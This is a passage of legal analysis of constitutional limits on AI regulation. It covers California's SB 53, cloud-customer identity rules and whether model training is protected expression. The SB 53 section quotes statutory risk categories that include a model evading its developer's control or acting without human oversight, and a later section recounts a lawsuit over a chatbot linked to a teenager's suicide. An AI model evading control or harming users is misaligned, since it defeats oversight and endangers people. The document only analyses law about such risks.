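The intrusion trigger burdens less harmless speech than the compute trigger, so it is both easier to defend in court and better policy. The choice is harder for a model that gives biological advice, because the compute trigger, though content-neutral, fits the risk poorly, and the biology test that fits it well depends on content. Using compute as a first filter, as Weil, Arnold and colleagues propose, would not make the biology test neutral, because the rule would still block the release of a model above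 the compute threshold based on what it had explained to the volunteers.

### The definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies on the basis of compute, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. No test of what a model can do brings the model under the act. Abilities come in through the definition of "catastrophic risk", which large developers have to address in their safety plans. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, by:

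- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Carrying out a cyberattack and evading control are acts, but "expert-level assistance" is mostly information, and the phrase closely resembles the "expert advice or assistance" that Roberts considered in *Holder*. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A similar exclusion in the release rule would help answer the objection about textbooks, but it would also require an official to compare a model's answers with publicly accessible sources, which would make the rule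 even more dependent on content.

SB 53 does not forbid release, so for now its definitions mainly affect what companies have to assess and write down. New York came closer to the release rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, either through one of the same four kinds of weapon or through a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

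The New York text defined the weapons harm by its result and did not mention assistance. That wording would probably have made no difference for a model that only gives advice, for the same reason as in Cohen's case. The ban would have been much easier to defend as content-neutral when applied to a model that acts by itself. New York's 2026 amendments removed the ban and brought the act's definitions close to California's.

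## Identifying cloud customers, 2021–2026, and the privacy of association

California and New York impose duties on developers. The identification rule instead applies to the companies that rent computers to developers. It requires these companies only to identify their customers, so it needs no test of what a model can do or say. The main objection, which comes from customers, is that some people may stop renting computers or working together if the government can find out who they are.

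### What a provider would collect

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, sometimes through foreign resellers who kept no record of names, and moving to new servers before investigators caught up. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

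The department's export-control agency, BIS, combined the two orders in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covered any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The text, which a database of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would have made providers obtain from each foreign customer:

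- a name and address;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number; and
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer used the account, with the date and time of each use.

If the customer was a company or other group, the provider also had to identify every individual who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it. BIS decided not to ask for national identification numbers because it thought that would be burdensome and unnecessary.

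The proposal exempted American customers and counted anyone located in the United States as American. But a provider can't tell who is exempt without asking everyone. BIS accepted this and said that providers would collect the basic information from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. Americans would therefore also have lost some anonymity when renting servers.

The provider would have kept these records until two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and would have limited access to employees who needed it. Each year, the provider would have sent the government a description of its checks, with figures such as the number of customers, but no general list of names. Investigators would have had to request any name they wanted.

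A stricter rule covered large training runs. A provider had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department once it knew, or had good reason to know, that a foreign customer's rental could result in such a run. The report would include the customer's identifying details, the estimated number of operations, the planned dates and the customer's precautions against theft of the model weights. BIS left the exact reporting threshold to later rules; Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

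The proposal described the models of concern as ones that could aid cyberattacks, but its list of examples included generating disinformation. A state that adopts the list should omit that example, because it would make the reporting duty depend on the content of a model's output.

### What became of the proposals

BIS appears never to have adopted the 2024 rule, which AGORA still listed as a proposal in March 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order that January, which removed the basis for the training reports, but he did not revoke his own 2021 order. Some commenters on the plans had doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, agreed with the aim but called the proposed solutions ineffective.

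By then the main worry in Washington was China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga told the House (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). An earlier version had died in the Senate (Caixin Global, 2026).

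The Senate had not passed the new version by mid-November, when Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) still described it as proposed. In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

BIS issued an interim rule without waiting for Congress, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's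 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule also brings in customer identification indirectly, because BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. If a data centre won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the problem before making the sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

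These federal measures avoid most of the constitutional difficulty because they target foreigners. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The identification rule covers large customers of any nationality, so an American group could challenge it.

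### Members and donors

In 1956 Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, because it had not registered as an out-of-state corporation. A judge ordered it to produce its records, including the names and addresses of all its members in Alabama. The NAACP produced nearly everything except the membership list, and the judge fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for the organisation, which had shown that members lost jobs and faced threats when their names became known. Justice Harlan reasoned that people will leave a group, or never join, if membership exposes them to such treatment, even by private citizens. Alabama also couldn't explain why it needed the names of ordinary members to decide whether the NAACP had to register.

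California's demand in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) looked much milder. The state required charities that raised money there to file the names and addresses of their major donors, generally people who had given more than $5,000 in a year. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year. California promised to keep the filings confidential, but nearly 2,000 had ended up on its website. The trial judge found "not a single, concrete instance" in which collecting them in advance had helped an investigation.

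The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts applied exacting scrutiny, a test for laws that compel people to disclose their associations. The government must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest, and the law must be narrowly tailored to that interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Roberts accepted that preventing charity fraud is important, but California was collecting sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities when it could have asked only the few it was investigating. Justice Thomas would have applied strict scrutiny, and two other justices in the majority did not choose between the two tests.

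Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the challengers should have to prove that disclosure would harm their donors, many of whom were happy to have their gifts known. The majority said those donors' willingness did not save the law, because the state's demand was unnecessary for every donor. That reasoning makes a broad identification rule easier to attack, since a challenger would not need to find a customer who had suffered reprisals.

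The Court ruled on another demand for donors' names in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, which runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. The state wanted to ask some donors whether they had mistakenly thought the centres provided abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026). First Choice sued in federal court before any state court had ordered it to comply.

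All nine justices held that First Choice could sue. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the subpoena for donors' names had already injured First Choice because it would deter donors. Justice Gorsuch wrote that such demands discourage association even if only officials will see the names, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). The case went back to the Third Circuit, and the justices did not decide whether New Jersey was entitled to the names.

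### The reply from banking

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to record who holds each account, copy many cheques, and report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The California Bankers Association sued, and so did the ACLU, which argued that its bank's records could reveal its members and donors just as Alabama's order would have revealed the NAACP's.

The Supreme Court upheld the rules 6–3 in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Justice Rehnquist called the ACLU's claim premature because its bank held the records and the government could get them only through legal process, such as a subpoena. The ACLU also could not challenge the reporting rules, because it had not said that it dealt in large amounts of cash. Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult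 questions, since financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs.

A duty on cloud providers to record who their large customers are closely resembles the duty in *Shultz*. *First Choice* does not change that, because nobody had yet demanded the ACLU's records in *Shultz*. But *First Choice* suggests that a group can go to court as soon as an official demands records that identify its members. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) describes the decision as a new tool for recipients of many kinds of government demand.

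First Choice, however, received its own subpoena, whereas an investigator who wanted to know about a cloud customer would send the subpoena to the provider, and the customer might never hear of it. A legislature could require the provider to tell the customer before complying, unless a judge orders secrecy. Under a definition in the 2024 proposal, identification programmes would cover notice to customers about disclosure, but the detailed provisions didn't specify when a customer would get that notice.

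### Three customers

The burden of the identification rule varies widely among customers. The illustrative figures below use the chip speed assumed for the training cap and a price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Customer | Rental | Operations | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial laboratory | 29,000 chips for 100 days | 10^26 | $139 million |
| Dissident research group | 16 chips for 10 days | 5.5 × 10^21 | $7,680 |
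| Individual | 1 chip for 5 hours | 7.2 × 10^18 | $10 |

The laboratory has the weakest claim to privacy of association. A customer spending $139 million on computing signs a contract, so the provider already knows who it is. The laboratory may not want a rival to learn that it is training a new model, but that is a concern about trade secrets. Buying from the same company as thousands of strangers isn't the kind of association for which the NAACP won protection.

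The research group's claim is much stronger. Suppose its twelve members study police misuse of AI, and several work for companies that would fire them for it. The account may be in the treasurer's name, but a log of IP addresses and times could show where each member connected from, which comes close to a membership list. If the group could prove that its members faced reprisals, it might win an exemption from a rule that is valid for everyone else. Ohio's branch of the Socialist Workers Party, which had about 60 members and had long been harassed, won such an exemption from a campaign-finance disclosure law in *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982).

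An individual customer has no fellow members to protect, but may want to speak anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The identification rule is more like requiring a print shop to record who paid for the leaflets, since it would not make anyone sign what they publish. Leaving a leaflet unsigned would still protect its author from angry neighbours, but not from an official who can obtain the shop's records. An identity check that precedes speech can still be valid, however. The Court upheld age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

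A threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude both the research group and the individual. So would the November rule's threshold of 750 chips, which corresponds to about 2.6 × 10^24 operations over 100 days. This answers much of the objection in *Americans for Prosperity*. California collected names from tens of thousands of charities in case a few turned out to be fraudulent, whereas a rule with a high threshold would identify only customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. The records would probably also be more useful, because a hacker can rent one server with a stolen card but would find it hard to buy $139 million worth of computing under a false name.

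A high threshold misses the ordinary hackers who prompted the 2021 order. A government that also wanted their names would have to check small accounts and defend that burden separately.

The threshold might also have to fall, like the training cap. If a legislature divided it by three every year, it would apply to the research group in the ninth year. A laboratory could also stay below the threshold by renting from several providers at once. Making providers compare customer lists would catch this but spread the names further. Requiring the customer to declare its total rental, and punishing false declarations, would be less intrusive.

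### Where the records are kept

Even with a high threshold, a state should avoid building a central database of customers. If the provider keeps the records and an investigator has to ask for a particular one, this resembles the targeted inquiry that Roberts preferred to California's bulk collection. A duty to report each very large training run to the government is only slightly harder to defend, because there would be few reports and each would concern the activity that worries the government. An agency would still need to show that it used the reports.

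Government access to the provider's records also needs limits. Los Angeles used to let the police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers. A cloud provider could object on the same ground to a rule that let officials inspect its customer records on demand.

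Providers can also leak records. BIS wanted providers to keep them for two years so that investigators would have time to find them, but access logs reveal much more than a customer's name does. A legislature regulating large training runs could leave access logs out of the requirement and lose little, since it needs to know who rented 29,000 chips and doesn't need to know when each engineer signed in.

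### The provider's own claim

Checking a cloud customer's identity is conduct, like the booking checks in *HomeAway*. A rule requiring these checks can take away a customer's anonymity without limiting the provider's speech. The provider can still denounce the rule and promise its customers that it will fight every subpoena.

Reporting a training run requires the provider to communicate with the government, but the customer's name, the dates and the number of operations are facts about a transaction, like the drug prices in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*. The provider would have a stronger compelled-speech claim if it had to say whether the customer's model will be dangerous, because that is closer to the opinions demanded in *NetChoice v. Bonta* and concerns someone else's work.

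A provider might do better by asserting its customers' rights. The Supreme Court let the NAACP assert its members' rights partly because they could not sue in their own names without revealing themselves, and an anonymous cloud customer has the same problem. The comparison is imperfect because the NAACP shared a cause with its members, while a cloud company may be willing to hand over a customer's name. A customer who knows about the demand and can ask a judge for permission to sue under a pseudonym doesn't have to rely on the provider.

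## Whether training a model is itself expression, 2023–2026

A customer who rents 29,000 chips to train a model could claim that building the model is an expressive act, like editing a newspaper. This may be a better objection than one based on privacy. *Spence* requires that observers receive a message, and people watching the chips would not. But an editor doesn't need a single clear message, because selecting and arranging other people's words is already speech. If training counts as editing, the government can't defend the training cap as a rule on machinery alone.

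### The ruling on social media feeds

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove, rank or label their users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, as a facial challenge requires. To guide those courts, a majority explained that a company creates its own expressive product when it decides which posts to include in its main feed, how to rank them and which ones need a warning, even though other people wrote the posts. The Court had already said this of newspapers, cable companies and the organisers of a Boston parade. The majority also said that Texas's aim of changing the balance of views in feeds would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

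The Court did not need this explanation to reach its result. It also declined to consider feeds that respond only to each user's behavior, so it did not hold that every algorithm is expressive.

### The case for treating developers as editors

In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) extends *Moody* to AI developers. A model tends to reproduce the spread of viewpoints in its training text, so whoever picks the text influences the model's apparent opinions. The developer then sets objectives, decides which answers to reward and adds guardrails against hate speech or instructions for hacking. Barthold regards all these decisions as editorial choices. His best example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google for the opinion they saw in the pictures, and Google promptly changed the system.

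Barthold argues that developers can have First Amendment protection even if they let a model produce nearly any output. The organisers of the Boston parade were protected although they had admitted almost every group that applied, and Jackson Pollock made expressive work without knowing where each drop of paint would land. On Barthold's view, a court needs to find only some human choice along the chain, and should then ask whether the end product is expressive.

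"Some human choice somewhere" is too broad a standard, because it also covers cars. Engineers make thousands of choices about how a car should look and feel, and safety rules override many of them. Barthold would reply that a chatbot exists to produce words and a car does not. But that shifts the argument from the developer's choices to the chatbot's output, and many of the models that worry legislators also operate software.

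Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, an article published by Lawfare a few weeks after *Moody*, makes a bolder claim. Paradis treats a language model as pure speech, because its weights encode a body of text that was itself all expression. If a developer trained one model only on Fox News transcripts and another only on MSNBC's, they would give very different answers. Copyright law protects compilations for their selection and arrangement, and Paradis thinks the First Amendment should protect the curation of training data in the same way. The article says that the Chinese government audits training data precisely because the data shapes the ideas a model expresses. (Paradis limits the claim to language models, and assumes that a model of protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data gets.)

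Paradis concludes from this that even a law on a model's size must pass strict scrutiny, as a law on an image's resolution would. That goes too far. Music is fully protected, but in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to New York City's control of the volume at concerts in Central Park. The Court also applied intermediate scrutiny to the must-carry rules for cable companies, even though those companies exercise editorial judgment over their channels. A developer could therefore win the argument about expression, and a court could still review a neutral cap on model size under the O'Brien test or something very like it.

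The comparison with a feed is also imperfect, because *Moody* protects a company that presents a compilation to others. Someone who opens a feed sees the posts the company selected, whereas someone who questions a model normally sees none of the documents used to train it. Paradis asks at what point encoding speech into a model strips the speech of its protection. One answer is that a compiler's protection ends when nobody receives the compilation. Choosing training data would then resemble a novelist's choice of what to read before writing. The government may not ban that reading because of the ideas in it, but rules unrelated to those ideas, such as a library's opening hours, can limit it.

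Barthold's second argument for protecting developers starts from the public's right to receive information. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction under an ordinance that made sellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, even if they didn't know its contents. Sellers would have stocked fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold applies this reasoning to any pressure on an AI company to limit what its models produce. The argument is strong against a law that makes developers liable for a model's output, but much weaker against a cap on compute, because the ordinance in *Smith* depended on what the books contained. A cap is closer to *Arcara*, where closing a bookshop drew no First Amendment review.

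### A machine built to say almost anything

Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) makes the fullest case on the other side. Salib begins with software that clearly expresses something. In the video game *Papers, Please*, the player works as a border agent in a totalitarian state, and the game's creator made sure its events fit that theme. Similarly, someone who builds a bot to repost praise of Donald Trump must first choose that message and then make sure the bot repeats it.

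The makers of a general language model, by contrast, want a system that can discuss any subject, including ones they know nothing about, such as the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm. The model may call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone who built it prefers George, and nobody at the company would consider that a fault. Salib treats agreement between a model and its developer as a coincidence, like a stopped clock showing the right time.

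In Salib's view, training a model to behave well does not make its outputs the developer's speech. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says, "I love Aunt Jennifer," the mother may still dislike Aunt Jennifer, and no one would take the child's words for hers.

A Lawfare essay on SB 1047 by Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein applies the same reasoning to regulation. It accepts that general models can be tools for composing or refining human expression, and that the First Amendment gives such tools some protection, though less than it gives speech. Paradis's article was partly a response to the essay.

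Scholars had already debated this question about simpler software. As Salib recounts, Stuart Benjamin wrote in 2013 that a search engine's results are its creators' speech, because the creators built their own ideas of quality into the ranking rules. Tim Wu disagreed, arguing that the creators mostly wanted the program to perform a task, and that without some legal limit every machine would count as its maker's speech. Benjamin accepted that an algorithm might one day stop reflecting human decisions about what to produce, and Salib thinks this has now happened.

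One limit of Salib's article for the training cap is that its thesis concerns outputs. Salib says that fine-tuning a model might itself be expressive even if nothing the model later produces is the developer's speech. He doubts that it is, comparing the people who rate a model's answers to a factory worker who rejects a faulty brake shoe, but the article doesn't defend that view. So it is wrong to cite the article as proof that training is not expression.

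The other limit is that both the article and the essay came before the decision in *Moody*. Salib discussed the case while it was pending and described an editor as someone who receives, evaluates and chooses to publish a piece of speech. The majority required less, protecting companies that enforce written standards across billions of posts, most of which no employee ever reads. A developer who enforces written standards across millions of conversations can now argue that it does something similar.

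### Barrett's question and the order in Garcia

Justice Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about automation. She thought that if people decide to remove posts that favour a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their judgment even when the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a company that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the tool to determine what is hateful. She asked whether any human being has then made an expressive choice about a particular post, but left the question open.

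A judge in Florida soon relied on it. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a Character Technologies chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and she sued the company. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, on First Amendment grounds. Conway refused in May 2025. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage.

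The judge in *Garcia* did not rule out that the chatbot's output was speech, and more evidence might have changed her view. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. She had no reason to decide whether choosing training data or fine-tuning a model is expressive, because the company's defence concerned only the chatbot's output. The case later settled, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts. Governments that cite *Garcia* as a ruling that AI developers have no speech rights considerably overstate it.

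Barthold complains that judges have treated Barrett's questions as answers, and lists a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on social media feeds as another example. He also objects that a test of human choice would be unworkable, asking whether an editor who ran an article because of a coin toss would lose protection. That is a fair point about editors, but nobody doubts that a newspaper article expresses something. There is greater doubt about building a model, and Barrett's distinction is useful there because people write instructions for some parts of the process, while a program works out nearly everything in others.

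### Four stages of building a model

The claim that training is editorial expression is much stronger for the last stage of the work than for the first, and it is weakest for the bulk computation in between. The debate often overlooks these differences by treating training as a single act.

| Stage | What people decide | Editorial claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Which sources to include and what to filter out | Modest, but real if they filter by viewpoint |
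| Bulk computation | The number of weights, the chips, the settings | Very weak |
| Fine-tuning for behaviour | Which answers to reward, and which values they reflect | Strong for manner and opinions, weak for technical skill |
| System instructions | The exact words that the model receives before each conversation | Strongest |

The amount of training data weakens the claim at the first stage. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, on several hundred billion words, according to Salib. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 2,000 years to read 300 billion. Developers use that much data because a model needs it to write coherently, not because they want to pass on what each document said. Still, a developer that leaves out neo-Nazi forums has made a judgment about ideas. A state order to put them back for the sake of balance would look a lot like the Texas law,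 while an ordinary privacy or copyright rule would not.

In the bulk computation, engineers choose how many weights to use and how fast to adjust them, but they do not choose which patterns the model picks up and could not list most of them. This is the easiest stage to call conduct. The Fox News and MSNBC models in Paradis's example would go through the same computation, and they would use the same number of operations if they were the same size and learned from the same number of tokens. The example shows that a model's viewpoint is affected by its data but not by the number of operations used to train it.

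Fine-tuning is harder to classify because the same technique can serve very different purposes. Often people rate the model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness and danger, and the developer uses their ratings to decide which answers to reward. If a rater marks down a program because it crashes, the comparison with a faulty brake shoe fits. But if a rater marks down an answer for taking sides on abortion because the company's written policy forbids it, that is hard to distinguish from what the platforms did in *Moody*, and a law ordering the company to reverse its policy would probably face strict scrutiny.

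System instructions are ordinary text that a developer places before each conversation, separately from training, to tell the model how to behave. Users usually don't see them. When xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok in July 2025, Grok's answers changed markedly. Because the instructions are addressed to a machine, they aren't speech to the public in the usual sense and work more like a newspaper's style guide. But developers most resemble editors when they write these instructions, because people choose the words in order to affect what readers will see.

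Paradis would probably rank the stages differently. The article gives the strictest protection to the data in the weights and less to algorithms, which it treats as instructions. It describes Google's rewriting of users' prompts, the apparent cause of the Viking pictures, as an algorithmic fix. This ranking seems backwards, because Google's decision to add diversity to people's prompts was a far more deliberate statement than anything in the web pages its models had learned from.

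### What the training cap touches

A cap of 10^26 operations applies to the total, but most of that total is bulk computation. The part of fine-tuning that shapes a model's manner needs very little compute. Suppose a developer takes a model with a trillion weights and trains it further on a billion tokens of carefully written conversations. By the usual formula, that takes

6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 operations

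or 0.006 percent of the cap. Writing new system instructions takes no training at all. The developer could retrain the model to be devout, sarcastic or libertarian thousands of times over before the extra computation came near the threshold. Longer post-training uses far more compute, but it includes work on mathematics and coding, where the program rewards the model for getting the answer right.

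Developers can still argue that the cap limits how much text they may compile into a model, much as an eight-page limit would restrict a newspaper. A judge might accept that, since a page limit would burden editors whatever they print. But the argument would bring in intermediate scrutiny, which the government should be preparing for anyway, and developers can use the permitted operations on any text. A page limit also forces an editor to leave out articles, whereas a developer under the cap might train on the same documents with a smaller model.

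If the cap counted all later training towards the total, as SB 53 does, a developer with a licensed model might need a new licence every time it adjusted how the model discusses politics. An official could then delay the changes with the best claim to be editorial. To avoid this, the licence should cover the original run and exempt small amounts of later fine-tuning. A threshold for later training of, say, 1 percent of the original run's compute would do this and still catch a developer who tried to split one very large run into two.

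### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, covered AI systems used for important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that xAI raised six constitutional claims and argued that developing an AI model is expressive.

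*xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) summarises xAI's free-speech claim that the law would force it to alter Grok's training, fine-tuning, system instructions and outputs to match Colorado's positions on contested subjects. In its complaint, xAI (2026) calls the law an effort to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", and quotes the warning in *Moody* about governments that change private speech to suit themselves. xAI's best evidence that Colorado had taken a side was the law's exemption for unequal treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

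The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, this was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. Three days later, with Colorado's agreement, a magistrate judge paused enforcement without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* correctly says that the order blocked the state from enforcing the law, but this could mislead readers into thinking that Colorado had opposed the pause.

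Colorado then replaced the law. SB 26-189, signed on 14 May, relies mainly on notices and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The privacy group EPIC says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new act removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged and may make some or all of its claims moot. The pause also covers the new act. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and the state may not enforce the act for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides that request. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the rules on 26 October.

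The suit has therefore produced no ruling on whether training is expression. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on 16 November, lists no request for an injunction, no amended complaint and no decision on the merits. If xAI continues the suit, a dispute over notices would raise much the same compelled-speech questions as its California case, and the court might never reach the claim about training.

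### What a developer would have to change

xAI's claim against the original Colorado law was weaker than its complaint suggests, at least for ordinary lending and hiring. A bank that rejects loan applicants because of a model's scores has made a decision about them, and it isn't publishing an opinion. Barthold agrees that a state could ban the use of a language model for racially discriminatory hiring. If the developer has to retrain the model so that the bank can obey the law, most of the burden comes from regulating loans.

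The claim is stronger when the same general model is used both to score loan applicants and to answer questions from the public. Changing its data or fine-tuning to even out the scores might also change its answers about race for everyone else. xAI could perhaps avoid this by offering lenders a separate version. If it couldn't, a court would have to take seriously the complaint that a lending rule was changing what millions of people read.

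A compute limit doesn't create this problem. A developer can comply with the training cap by applying for a licence or training a smaller model, and neither requires it to change the model's opinions on race or anything else. The security duty affects the developer's editorial choices even less, because a company can encrypt its weights and restrict server access without changing the data, the fine-tuning or the instructions. Barthold, who thinks AI outputs deserve full protection, accepts that states may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity, data practices and energy use.

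The release rule does reach fine-tuning. A developer whose model explains how to make a pathogen would probably train it to refuse or filter biology papers out of its data, and both are choices about what the model will say. The rule would therefore put pressure on the stages where the developer has a real claim to editorial judgment, though the state would not be correcting a political slant, as Texas tried to. The part of the rule on cyberattacks puts less pressure on those choices, because a developer can often satisfy it by training the model not to break into servers. That training changes what the model does with its tools, and the model can still explain how such attacks work.

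## Direct and incidental burdens in the Supreme Court, 2025–2026

If the release rule leads a developer to filter biology papers out of its training data, a court has to decide whether the rule regulates speech directly or burdens it only incidentally. The Supreme Court considered versions of that question in three cases between January 2025 and March 2026. The government won the cases about a Chinese-owned video app and pornographic websites, and lost the one about a counsellor in Colorado.

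### Who controls TikTok

More than 170 million Americans use TikTok, an app whose algorithm chooses short videos for each user. Its parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China and must assist the Chinese government's intelligence work. In 2024 Congress made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless TikTok's American business separated from Chinese control. TikTok, ByteDance and some users sued.

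In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring a sale of TikTok. The justices first considered whether the First Amendment applied. The law did not regulate people who make videos, and it regulated the companies only through the sale requirement. TikTok's lawyers could not name a case in which the Court had treated a rule on corporate control as a direct regulation of expression, and the justices were reluctant to create one. They thought TikTok's complaint was closer to the successful challenge to the ink tax, which argued that a law aimed at something non-expressive fell disproportionately on speakers. The government did not dispute that a sale was commercially impossible within the 270 days allowed, so the law would in practice ban the app.

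The Court admitted that it had never clearly explained when such a burden triggers First Amendment scrutiny, and it did not do so here. It noted that the law concerned a foreign government that Congress regarded as an adversary, and that several causal steps separated the sale requirement from any lost speech. These features might have meant that the First Amendment did not apply, but the Court assumed that it did and considered whether the law satisfied it. Justice Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied, because TikTok expresses itself by compiling videos and the law barred anyone from distributing the result.

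The justices held that the law was content-neutral as applied to TikTok. Congress had acted because of who controlled the platform, and TikTok could not have escaped the law by changing its videos. The government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, such as their locations and contact lists, a goal unrelated to what anyone posts. The justices therefore applied only intermediate scrutiny.

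TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get it. The Court answered that Congress could reasonably infer the danger even if China had not yet used its power over ByteDance, and it gave extra weight to the government's judgment on national security. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. But officials had spent years negotiating a security agreement without success, and intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. The ban was also conditional, since a sale would end it.

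The government's second reason was to stop China from secretly changing what Americans see on the app, which sounds much more like a reason about content. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, rejected it: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The other justices avoided ruling on it by finding that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. The House committee's report had focused overwhelmingly on data, and no legislator seems to have disputed the risk.

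A government could use that approach to defend a training cap whose findings mention both accidents and falsehoods. It would have to show that the legislature would have adopted the cap because of accidents alone, which is easier if the committee reports and debates are mostly about accidents. But the justices used this test because TikTok's side had proposed it, and they left open which test applies in other cases.

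### Who may train or hold a model

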